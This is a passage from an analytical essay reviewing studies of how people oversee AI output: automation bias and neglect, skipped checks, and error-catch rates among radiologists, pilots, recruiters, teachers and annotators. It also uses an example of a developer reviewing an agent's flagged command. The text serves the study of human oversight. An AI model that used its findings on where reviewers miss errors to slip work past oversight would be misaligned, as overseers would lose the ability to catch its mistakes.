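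Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions. But on average the estimates came no closer to the specialists' answers, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The predictions improved the estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was unsure. By contrast, seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not been given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

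To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights like those in the formula for conservatism and base-rate neglect, with the radiologist's own reading in place of the base rate. A perfect reasoner would give both sources a weight of 1. The radiologists weighted their own reading at 0.87 and the AI's prediction at 0.26. At a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 18 multiplies them by only about 2. The researchers call this automation neglect, and use "automation bias" only for giving the AI more weight than one's own judgement.

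Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. Someone who takes full account of their own reading but under-responds to the AI adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If that adjustment changes their decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too, so the AI can only help. The harm suggests that the radiologists made a second error by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

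Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. By itself, that prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives about 50% when there is such a shadow, then 30% is lower than expected and should make the radiologist less worried. Someone who forgets that the AI saw the same shadow becomes more worried instead. The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them, according to the statistical benchmark.

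Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the apparent strength of the AI's evidence:

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI's prediction on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Looks weaker than it is, or equally strong | 25% | 11 percentage points smaller |
| Looks stronger than it is | 54% | 3 points larger |
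| Points the wrong way | 22% | 4 points larger |

These gains and losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by how common they are, which is why there is no average benefit. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

The study treated the specialists' opinion as the correct answer, and that opinion can be wrong about a patient, but the results held up under several other definitions. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the cases. The estimated weights deserve more caution than the main result because the researchers had not registered that part of the analysis in advance. The study is also a working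 paper that has not gone through peer review.

The developer can make the same mistake about overlap. If the monitor flags a command because it contains the word "delete", and the developer is already nervous for that reason, the red line adds almost nothing. But the line about another program writing to the folder an hour ago deserves nearly full weight, because the developer could not have seen that in the prompt. A reviewer who gave it a quarter of that weight would discard most of the information the monitor adds.

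### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

The radiologists gave the AI little weight, which seems to conflict with the many cases of people following automated advice too readily. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, in which the user treats the AI's output as conclusive.

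They describe two ways of making this mistake. One is to assume at the start that harm and safety are equally likely, as did the developer who put the chance of harm after a warning at 94.7%. The other is to confuse the chance of a warning given harm with the chance of harm given a warning, which would give an answer of 90%, the monitor's hit rate, instead of 15.4%.

The proposal lets researchers assess a decision even when nobody can check the outcome. In hiring, for instance, nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done, but researchers can still ask whether the manager took the base rate into account. Mikhaylova and colleagues designed an interface in which the user first enters their own estimate, then sees the AI's suggestion and its reliability, and then gets the combined probability. They had not yet tested it when they published the proposal.

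The proposal has two weaknesses as a general explanation of automation bias. It can explain why someone believes a false alarm but, like base-rate neglect in general, not why the same person trusts a monitor's silence. It also predicts the wrong result for the radiologists. Before they saw the AI's prediction, they believed their own reading, and they gave that reading more than three times the weight of the prediction. The proposal may suit people who have no strong view of their own. A developer who has never opened "old-exports" has little to check the agent's description against, whereas a radiologist has an X-ray and years of training. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of reviewer directly.

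### What people infer from an AI's mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Such beliefs could come from experience with people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect an AI to find the same tasks difficult as people do. A person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, so people draw the same conclusion about an AI that fails one, even though it may solve much harder sums.

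The first experiments used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model at the time, answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Participants who predicted its answers nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. Participants lowered their expectations more after seeing the AI fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one.

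Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", 15% ended up using it for everything and 73% found the best policy. After seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, many participants apparently assumed it would beat them on easy ones too.

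Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. Every answer was useless, but some mistakes were more understandable. In their example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one or, more strangely, on brands of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose a link to it over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

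It is less clear that the parents were wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the chatbot was highly accurate overall, but the parents had seen only its failures. Among many chatbots, a strange mistake might well be a sign of a worse system, and an experiment with a single chatbot can't rule that out. The mathematics experiments are better evidence that people misjudged the AI, because the participants' expectations did not match its record.

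If people judge monitors in the same way, some false alarms will damage trust more than others. A warning on a command that only lists the files in a folder looks absurd, and the developer may distrust the monitor for weeks afterward, while a false alarm on a deletion looks like reasonable caution. Yet both count equally when estimating how often the monitor is right. Conversely, a developer who has watched the agent solve a hard programming problem may trust it too much on simple questions, such as whether a folder is out of date.

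## Whether reviewers check what the AI has done

A developer who has read the red line and correctly put the chance of harm at about 15% still has to open the folder to check. The rational model's fourth assumption is that reviewers check whenever doing so is worthwhile given what is at stake for the institution. In experiments, people often skip checks, but it is harder to show that skipping them was a mistake.

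### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computerised monitor with people who did it without one. The participants were students, not flight crews. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes them as 80 volunteers, half of whom flew with the aid. Skitka's NASA report, a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, describes 80 undergraduates who took part for course credit.

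Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. The screen also showed gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press a particular button. There were 100 such events. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but the gauges and map were always right.

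| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and 23% made all six. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to five more events out of 100 than those without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but by the NASA report's figures, that is true of the events the aid got wrong and not of the whole session.

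On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so exaggerated trust doesn't explain their errors. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They may have stopped watching the gauges because they regarded monitoring as the aid's job, however well they thought it did that job.

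Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where computer displays replace most of the old dials, fly simulated scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Skitka also mentions a parallel simulation in which two-pilot crews still showed automation bias. When she compared students working alone and in pairs, the second person made no difference to either kind of error.

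### How a better AI can lead to more mistakes

A reviewer who skips checks may be acting rationally. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who must decide whether a job candidate is good. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The recruiter can decide from the score alone, or make an effort that reveals whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0, and making the effort subtracts C.

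P is the chance that the candidate is good, given the score. A recruiter who skips the check and picks the more likely answer is wrong with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller. Under the c/L rule with a loss of 1, the check is therefore worth making only when P is between C and 1 − C.

The model describes the AI's precision by a number, a. Scores for good candidates have the density a × s^(a − 1), and scores for bad candidates have the density a × (1 − s)^(a − 1). When a is 1, all scores are equally likely for both groups, so the AI provides no information. As a rises, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives:

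P / (1 − P) = (s / (1 − s))^(a − 1)

If C is 0.1, the recruiter skips the check only when the odds are at least 9 to 1 in either direction. With a = 2, the recruiter checks every candidate who scores between 0.1 and 0.9. With a = 3, the same score is stronger evidence, so the recruiter checks only those between 0.25 and 0.75. The remaining errors are bad candidates who score above the upper limit and good ones who score below the lower limit. Their share is 0.1² = 1.00% with a = 2 and 0.25³ = 1.56% with a = 3.

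| Precision (a) | Errors if the recruiter always follows the AI | Candidates checked | Errors that remain | Share of the AI's errors caught | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.00% | 96% | 0.910 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.56% | 88% | 0.944 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% | 1.11% | 82% | 0.969 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.66% | 79% | 0.984 |

When a rises from 2 to 3, the AI's own errors halve, but the errors that remain after review rise by more than half. The recruiter is still better off, because the effort saved on checks outweighs the harm to the recruiter from the extra mistakes. An institution that cares only about mistakes would prefer the less accurate AI, at a = 2. An institution that also counts the recruiter's effort would prefer it too, if a wrong decision is more than seven times as bad for the institution as for the recruiter.

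From a = 3 onwards, the errors that remain become rarer again, but the recruiter still catches a shrinking share of the AI's mistakes. So a falling catch rate after an upgrade doesn't by itself show that reviewers have become careless.

The 0% error starting point is artificial because it assumes that checks always reveal the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and argues that the tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing it. The same assumption produces his result that algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underestimates the AI checks more candidates, and in the model an extra check can only help. But if the recruiter's own judgement is worse than the AI's, overruling the AI can make decisions less accurate.

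### 181 recruiters and 44 résumés

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software engineering job, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

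Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. The recruiters first judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, learning after each application whether they had been right. The main results come from the next 32 applications, for which they received no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

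| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a 10-point scale that includes confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | Not applicable | 53% | 74% | 85% |

These estimates adjust for differences between the recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect AIs led people to "fall asleep at the wheel", while the worse one kept them attentive. The evidence for the effect on accuracy is weak. The share of correct decisions differs by one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). On the 10-point scale, the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for.

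The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the title. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds more on each application. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had copied its every recommendation, but they used their own judgement and were right 74% of the time. He argues that for a simple prediction task like this, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to keep them attentive. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with the high-quality AI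 made worse decisions than those with no AI, although the estimates in the table are slightly better for recruiters with the high-quality AI.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other as having performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to these words instead of the AI's accuracy, in which case a more cautious description of the good AI might have kept them just as attentive. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

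Recruiters followed the worse AI in only 53% of decisions. If they had ignored it completely, and their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time. Perhaps some of them tended to go against its advice, which is different from checking it carefully.

By the c/L rule, the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI checked too much, and their behavior is the hardest to explain as a sensible saving of effort. They knew that the AI was right more than 99% of the time and had seen it perform in eight practice rounds. They could have earned almost the full bonus with almost no work by copying it, but they spent 19 seconds on each application and went against the AI about 15% of the time. Those who described themselves as experienced gained 11 percentage points from this AI, while the others gained 17.

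### What it would take to pay for checks

If reviewers have too little reason to check an AI's work, their employer could give them a greater stake in the result. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies a related choice, whether an employer should let a person or an AI make the final decision. The AI's choices may be closer to what the employer wants, but a person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to learn about the options. An employer who needs the person to learn about them may do better to leave the decision to that person and invest less in making the AI reliable.

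Bonuses have a problem of their own, which follows from the model that Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, use to study jobs. Their employer sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it, and can withhold pay but not impose a fine. Careful work always succeeds, while quick work succeeds with probability q. If care takes extra effort worth d, the payment for a good result must be at least:

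d / (1 − q)

A careless worker still collects the payment with probability q, so being careful raises the chance of payment by only 1 − q. If d, the extra effort careful work takes, is 2 and quick work succeeds 80% of the time, the payment must be at least 10 to make careful work worthwhile. If a better AI raises that success rate to 90%, the minimum becomes 20, and at 99% it is 200. In the main version of their model, AI instead increases d by making quick work easier by more than it eases careful work. They expect both versions to have similar effects. In either case, a firm may give up on careful work and redesign the job around quick work, even when careful work would create more value.

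Similarly, the company with the server can see that a database has disappeared, but not whether the developer opened the folder before approving the command. When harmful commands are rare, a developer who never checks will have a clean record for most of the year.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise complex machinery, objected to treating missed faults as proof of complacency. He set out the argument with Toshiyuki Inagaki in *Attention and complacency* (2000) and again in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). People can look at only one instrument at a time, so even a perfect monitor will miss a fault that appears and disappears while they are looking at another. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often an optimal monitor would look at each instrument and show that the operator looked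 less often. Moray called operators who look too often "sceptical" and those who look about as often as they should "eutactic".

By this standard, the developer who skips 9,415 unflagged commands and misses 10 harmful ones is eutactic, meaning that they check about as much as they should. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who had the nearly perfect AI were sceptical, because they checked more than they needed to.

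The students without the aid provide a rough comparison with an optimal monitor, since Skitka did not calculate how often one would have looked at the gauges. These students noticed 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce to the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they followed the target, and they reported about the same effort. The students with the aid therefore seem to have gained little from watching the gauges less. Low stakes don't explain the difference, because the students without the aid also had nothing to lose and still watched the gauges.

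The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Students with the aid had to divide their attention with an extra display, and an experiment with 80 people can miss a modest difference in tracking. The aid also announced 94% of events, which made the gauges less useful to these students than to the others, so even an optimal monitor would have looked less often with the aid than without it. We can't tell whether that justifies missing 41% of the unannounced events, because nobody measured how demanding a glance was. The theory of rational inattention has the same problem.

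### Cheaper checks, higher stakes and evidence in plain view

An experimenter can get around this problem by changing the effort or benefit of a check and seeing whether people respond. If people skip checks to save effort, they should check more when checking is easier, and the errors should nearly disappear when it takes almost no effort. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe fits the first prediction, since participants corrected more of the AI's mistakes when a correction took less work. But in Skitka's flight task, students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations even though a check took only a glance at another part of the screen. This is some of the best evidence that they were doing more than saving effort, although even a glance took their eyes off the moving target.

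Higher stakes should also lead to more checking. The Nairobi students spent longer on each question when the bonus was higher, and the developers in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they checked risky requests more carefully. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable are a partial exception, but professional pilots are used to answering for their decisions, so the experiment may have added little to the responsibility they already felt.

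A third approach is to remove the need to check by showing people the contrary evidence directly. Skitka did this in three studies with written scenarios. In the first, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which stated how reliable each source was. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

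The students as a group had no preference for the computer over the gauges. Their average score was 0.01, with +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable. In similar scenarios, the averages were −0.01 for a car (69 students) and 0.04 for a nuclear reactor (61 students).

Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. If they had looked at it and discounted it, they should have favoured the computer in these scenarios too. For the developer, this would mean the main difficulty is getting someone who is about to click allow to see the file dates.

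The scenarios were much easier than working in a real cockpit, though. The students had no aircraft to steer, and each question gave them the reliability figures that a real reviewer would have to remember or estimate. An average near zero can also hide individual preferences, as in the aircraft scenario, where one cluster of students leaned towards the gauges and the other towards the computer. People who are short of time might still look at a gauge and dismiss it.

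Students did show a different preference in the car and reactor scenarios, where one source indicated a problem and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. They tended to follow whichever source called for action. On the same scale, the average in the reactor scenario was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated that one was needed. The preference was stronger when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

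Skitka calls this an action bias, because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But the same choice can be right under the c/L rule. Suppose overheating and normal operation are equally likely at first, and the two sources err independently. If a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong, the chance of overheating is still 31%. An operator should then shut the reactor down if they consider a release of radioactivity more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, which would leave thousands of people without electricity for a few hours.

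## How many AI errors human review catches

A reviewer who looks for an error can still miss it, as when a developer opens "old-exports" but scrolls past the files with today's date. The rational model's fifth assumption is that a reviewer who looks for an error finds it. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that figure is poor evidence of how often this happens, because many testers probably never read the command. Experiments in which people only had to judge the AI's output are more useful.

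These experiments bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether human review gives better results than leaving the AI's output unchanged. The other is whether reviewers do as well as a rational person could with the same evidence. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and introduces no new ones is better than no reviewer, but does much worse than a rational person could if the evidence for the other half was on the screen.

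### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a checklist that marked each of the five answers right or wrong. A grade of 5 out of 10 appeared above it, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. In one version, four answers were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the grade was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right, so the work deserved a 2 and the grade was too lenient. A computer assigned the versions at random, and each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

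The study measured the gap between the teacher's grade and the deserved grade. The gap was 3 points for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged and 0 for one who counted the correct answers.

| | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Gap if nobody had changed the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (677 teachers) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 3 |
| Grade too lenient (662 teachers) | 1.93 | 1.81 | 3 |

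Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, the figure in their abstract. The AI label made no significant difference with the lenient grade, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for the harsh grade. A separate test found that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

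Teachers corrected a harsh AI less than they corrected a harsh colleague, but some press coverage reports the opposite. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, says that teachers intervened more against the AI. The gap is the distance between the teacher's grade and the right one, so a larger gap means a smaller correction. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, from the university where one of the researchers works, reports the finding correctly.

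Grades were clearly more accurate with review than without it, since the average gap was well below 3 in all four groups. But improvement was easy because every grade the teachers reviewed was wrong, so almost any change in the right direction helped. The experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct grade to a wrong one.

The teachers did badly by the standard of the rational model. They removed only about half of the error in the harsh grades and between a third and two fifths of it in the lenient ones, whoever had supposedly given the grade. These are averages, so some teachers may have corrected the grade fully while others left it alone. Some may also have had reasons not to give each answer equal weight, although the results held when the researchers moved the deserved grade up or down by a point. Unequal weighting wouldn't explain the effect of the label, because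 both groups were grading the same work, and the grade it deserved under the checklist didn't depend on who suggested the 5.

A teacher who skipped the checklist to save time might reasonably rely on the more reliable grader. Goulas and colleagues similarly suggest that a harsh AI seemed competent and responsible, and they attribute more than half of the effect to such perceptions. But teachers rated these qualities after entering their grades, so they may have been justifying the grades they had just given. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

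The grades had no consequences for any student, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers grading real pupils might count more carefully. They would also usually have no checklist.

### Checking values from emissions reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an annotation experiment with 2,784 online workers, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make with such tables. The results come from the last seven tables, for which four values were wrong and three were correct.

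Workers judged about 67% of the values correctly. Accepting every value would have been right for three out of seven, or 43%, so review again did better than no review. The share of errors they caught depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for which emissions count. Those rules were at the bottom of every screen, so a worker could see the evidence without recognising it.

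Workers also rejected correct values. Only 21% of them accepted the AI's correct value for one table from the company BlackBerry. Recognizing that the value was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

These figures give a rough estimate of when such review is worthwhile. If the four wrong values included one of each kind of error the researchers built in, workers caught about 67% of errors and rejected about 33% of correct values. If a missed error and a wrong rejection are equally bad, review improves the data only when more than a third of the AI's values are wrong. Leaving out the BlackBerry table lowers that threshold to about 13%. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the same workers would do more harm than good unless a missed error was much worse than a wrong rejection.

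People might reject less often if they knew that the AI was usually right, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would adjust quickly. The first three values were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, yet the two groups judged the last seven in much the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have had firm opinions about AI, or may have examined each table afresh. Ignoring the AI's record is sensible when a worker can easily read the right value off the table, but it discards useful information when the table is hard to read.

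Having to type in a correction made workers more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for workers who didn't have to type corrections, but there was no difference after adjustment for the workers' characteristics.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more, and sceptical workers were more accurate overall than those who favoured AI, although they rejected more correct values. In the Greek experiment, teachers said they distrusted AI but deferred to it anyway. These findings can both be true, because a sceptic can be more careful than an enthusiast even if both defer too much. Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, whereas Goulas and colleagues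 compared similar people who saw different labels. In the Greek data, too, the effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were confident with technology, although the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without a suggested value, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people worse at the task.

### Questions that reviewers can't answer alone

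The teachers and annotators could have found the answer themselves, but a reviewer of a capable AI often won't be able to. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do, usually with help from an AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple versions of this approach on two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

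In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly lower than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

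Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. The researchers credit the participants' own probing in 40 cases, or about 21% of the model's errors. These participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses or worked out the answer from the information it gave. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that stayed consistent.

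Participants caught 38% of the model's errors, but this didn't raise overall accuracy because they also abandoned right answers. By the same calculation, they ended up wrong in about 18% of the cases where the model was right, and the model was right three times as often as it was wrong.

A rational reviewer with nothing else to go on would have deferred more. Suppose a person and an AI make independent errors and give different answers to a question, and one of them is right. Then:

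odds that the AI is right = (AI's usual odds of being right) / (person's usual odds of being right)

The model's usual odds of being right were 3 to 1, and the participants' were about 1.2 to 1. When the two disagreed, the odds that the model was right were therefore about 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance. A participant should have overruled the model only after finding evidence strong enough to outweigh those odds.

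Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, these participants did better than the others when the model was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave them much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they stated an initial view, read GPT-4's answer and supporting argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. One group also received a GPT-4-generated list of questions worth investigating.

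The group given a list of suggested lines of research was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, not a significant difference. The freelancers spent up to 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so the list may have been poor. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of the 106.

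If people are right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 39% of questions with two possible answers. Each would be right in about half of those disagreements, so always following either one would leave accuracy at about 75%. To do better, reviewers have to know which side has the better-supported answer to a particular question, and they were supposed to learn this from the online research.

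After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This departs from the rational model, in which sound evidence, correctly weighed, should on average lower a person's confidence in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A freelancer who confirmed one of the AI's claims may have taken this as support for its conclusion, even if the mistake lay elsewhere. Misleading web pages could also contribute, since the web may be unhelpful on the same questions that an AI gets wrong. Money doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, also became more confident in wrong ones.

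In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions participants did worse if they talked with the model at length. They suggest that people had done well largely by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

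### Dividing the work by confidence

A person and an AI together can do better than either alone if they can tell whose judgement to use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for this, drawn from earlier research: the two must make different errors, and there must be a way to exploit the difference.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind study what they call amplified oversight, the use of AI to improve people's supervision of AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they had both people and an AI rate whether statements in an AI's output were true, then combined the two sets of ratings according to how confident the AI was. The combined ratings were more accurate than either set alone.

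A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still raise accuracy by deciding only the statements on which the AI is unsure. In an invented example, an AI is confident about 80% of statements, and is right about 95% of those and 55% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 87%. If a person who is right 75% of the time on every kind of statement decides the ones on which the AI is unsure, overall accuracy rises to 91%. The gain disappears if the statements that are hard for the AI are just as hard for the person. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, because the person never reviews the errors it makes confidently.

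Jain and colleagues also gave people an AI assistant for checking facts, which improved their accuracy by an amount that depended on what it displayed. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and evidence, and had to reach a conclusion themselves, their trust better matched how often the AI was right.

That result may also partly explain why research helped Recchia's freelancers so little. They had plenty of access to evidence, but they looked for it after reading the AI's conclusion. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different tasks and models. Even if the conclusion were hidden, the AI would still influence reviewers by choosing which evidence to show.

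### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments show how much worse skilled people can perform when they get wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this effect. The review reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

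| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large even for the most experienced group. But it overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the baseline is readings in which the radiologist had a correct suggestion, not readings made without AI.

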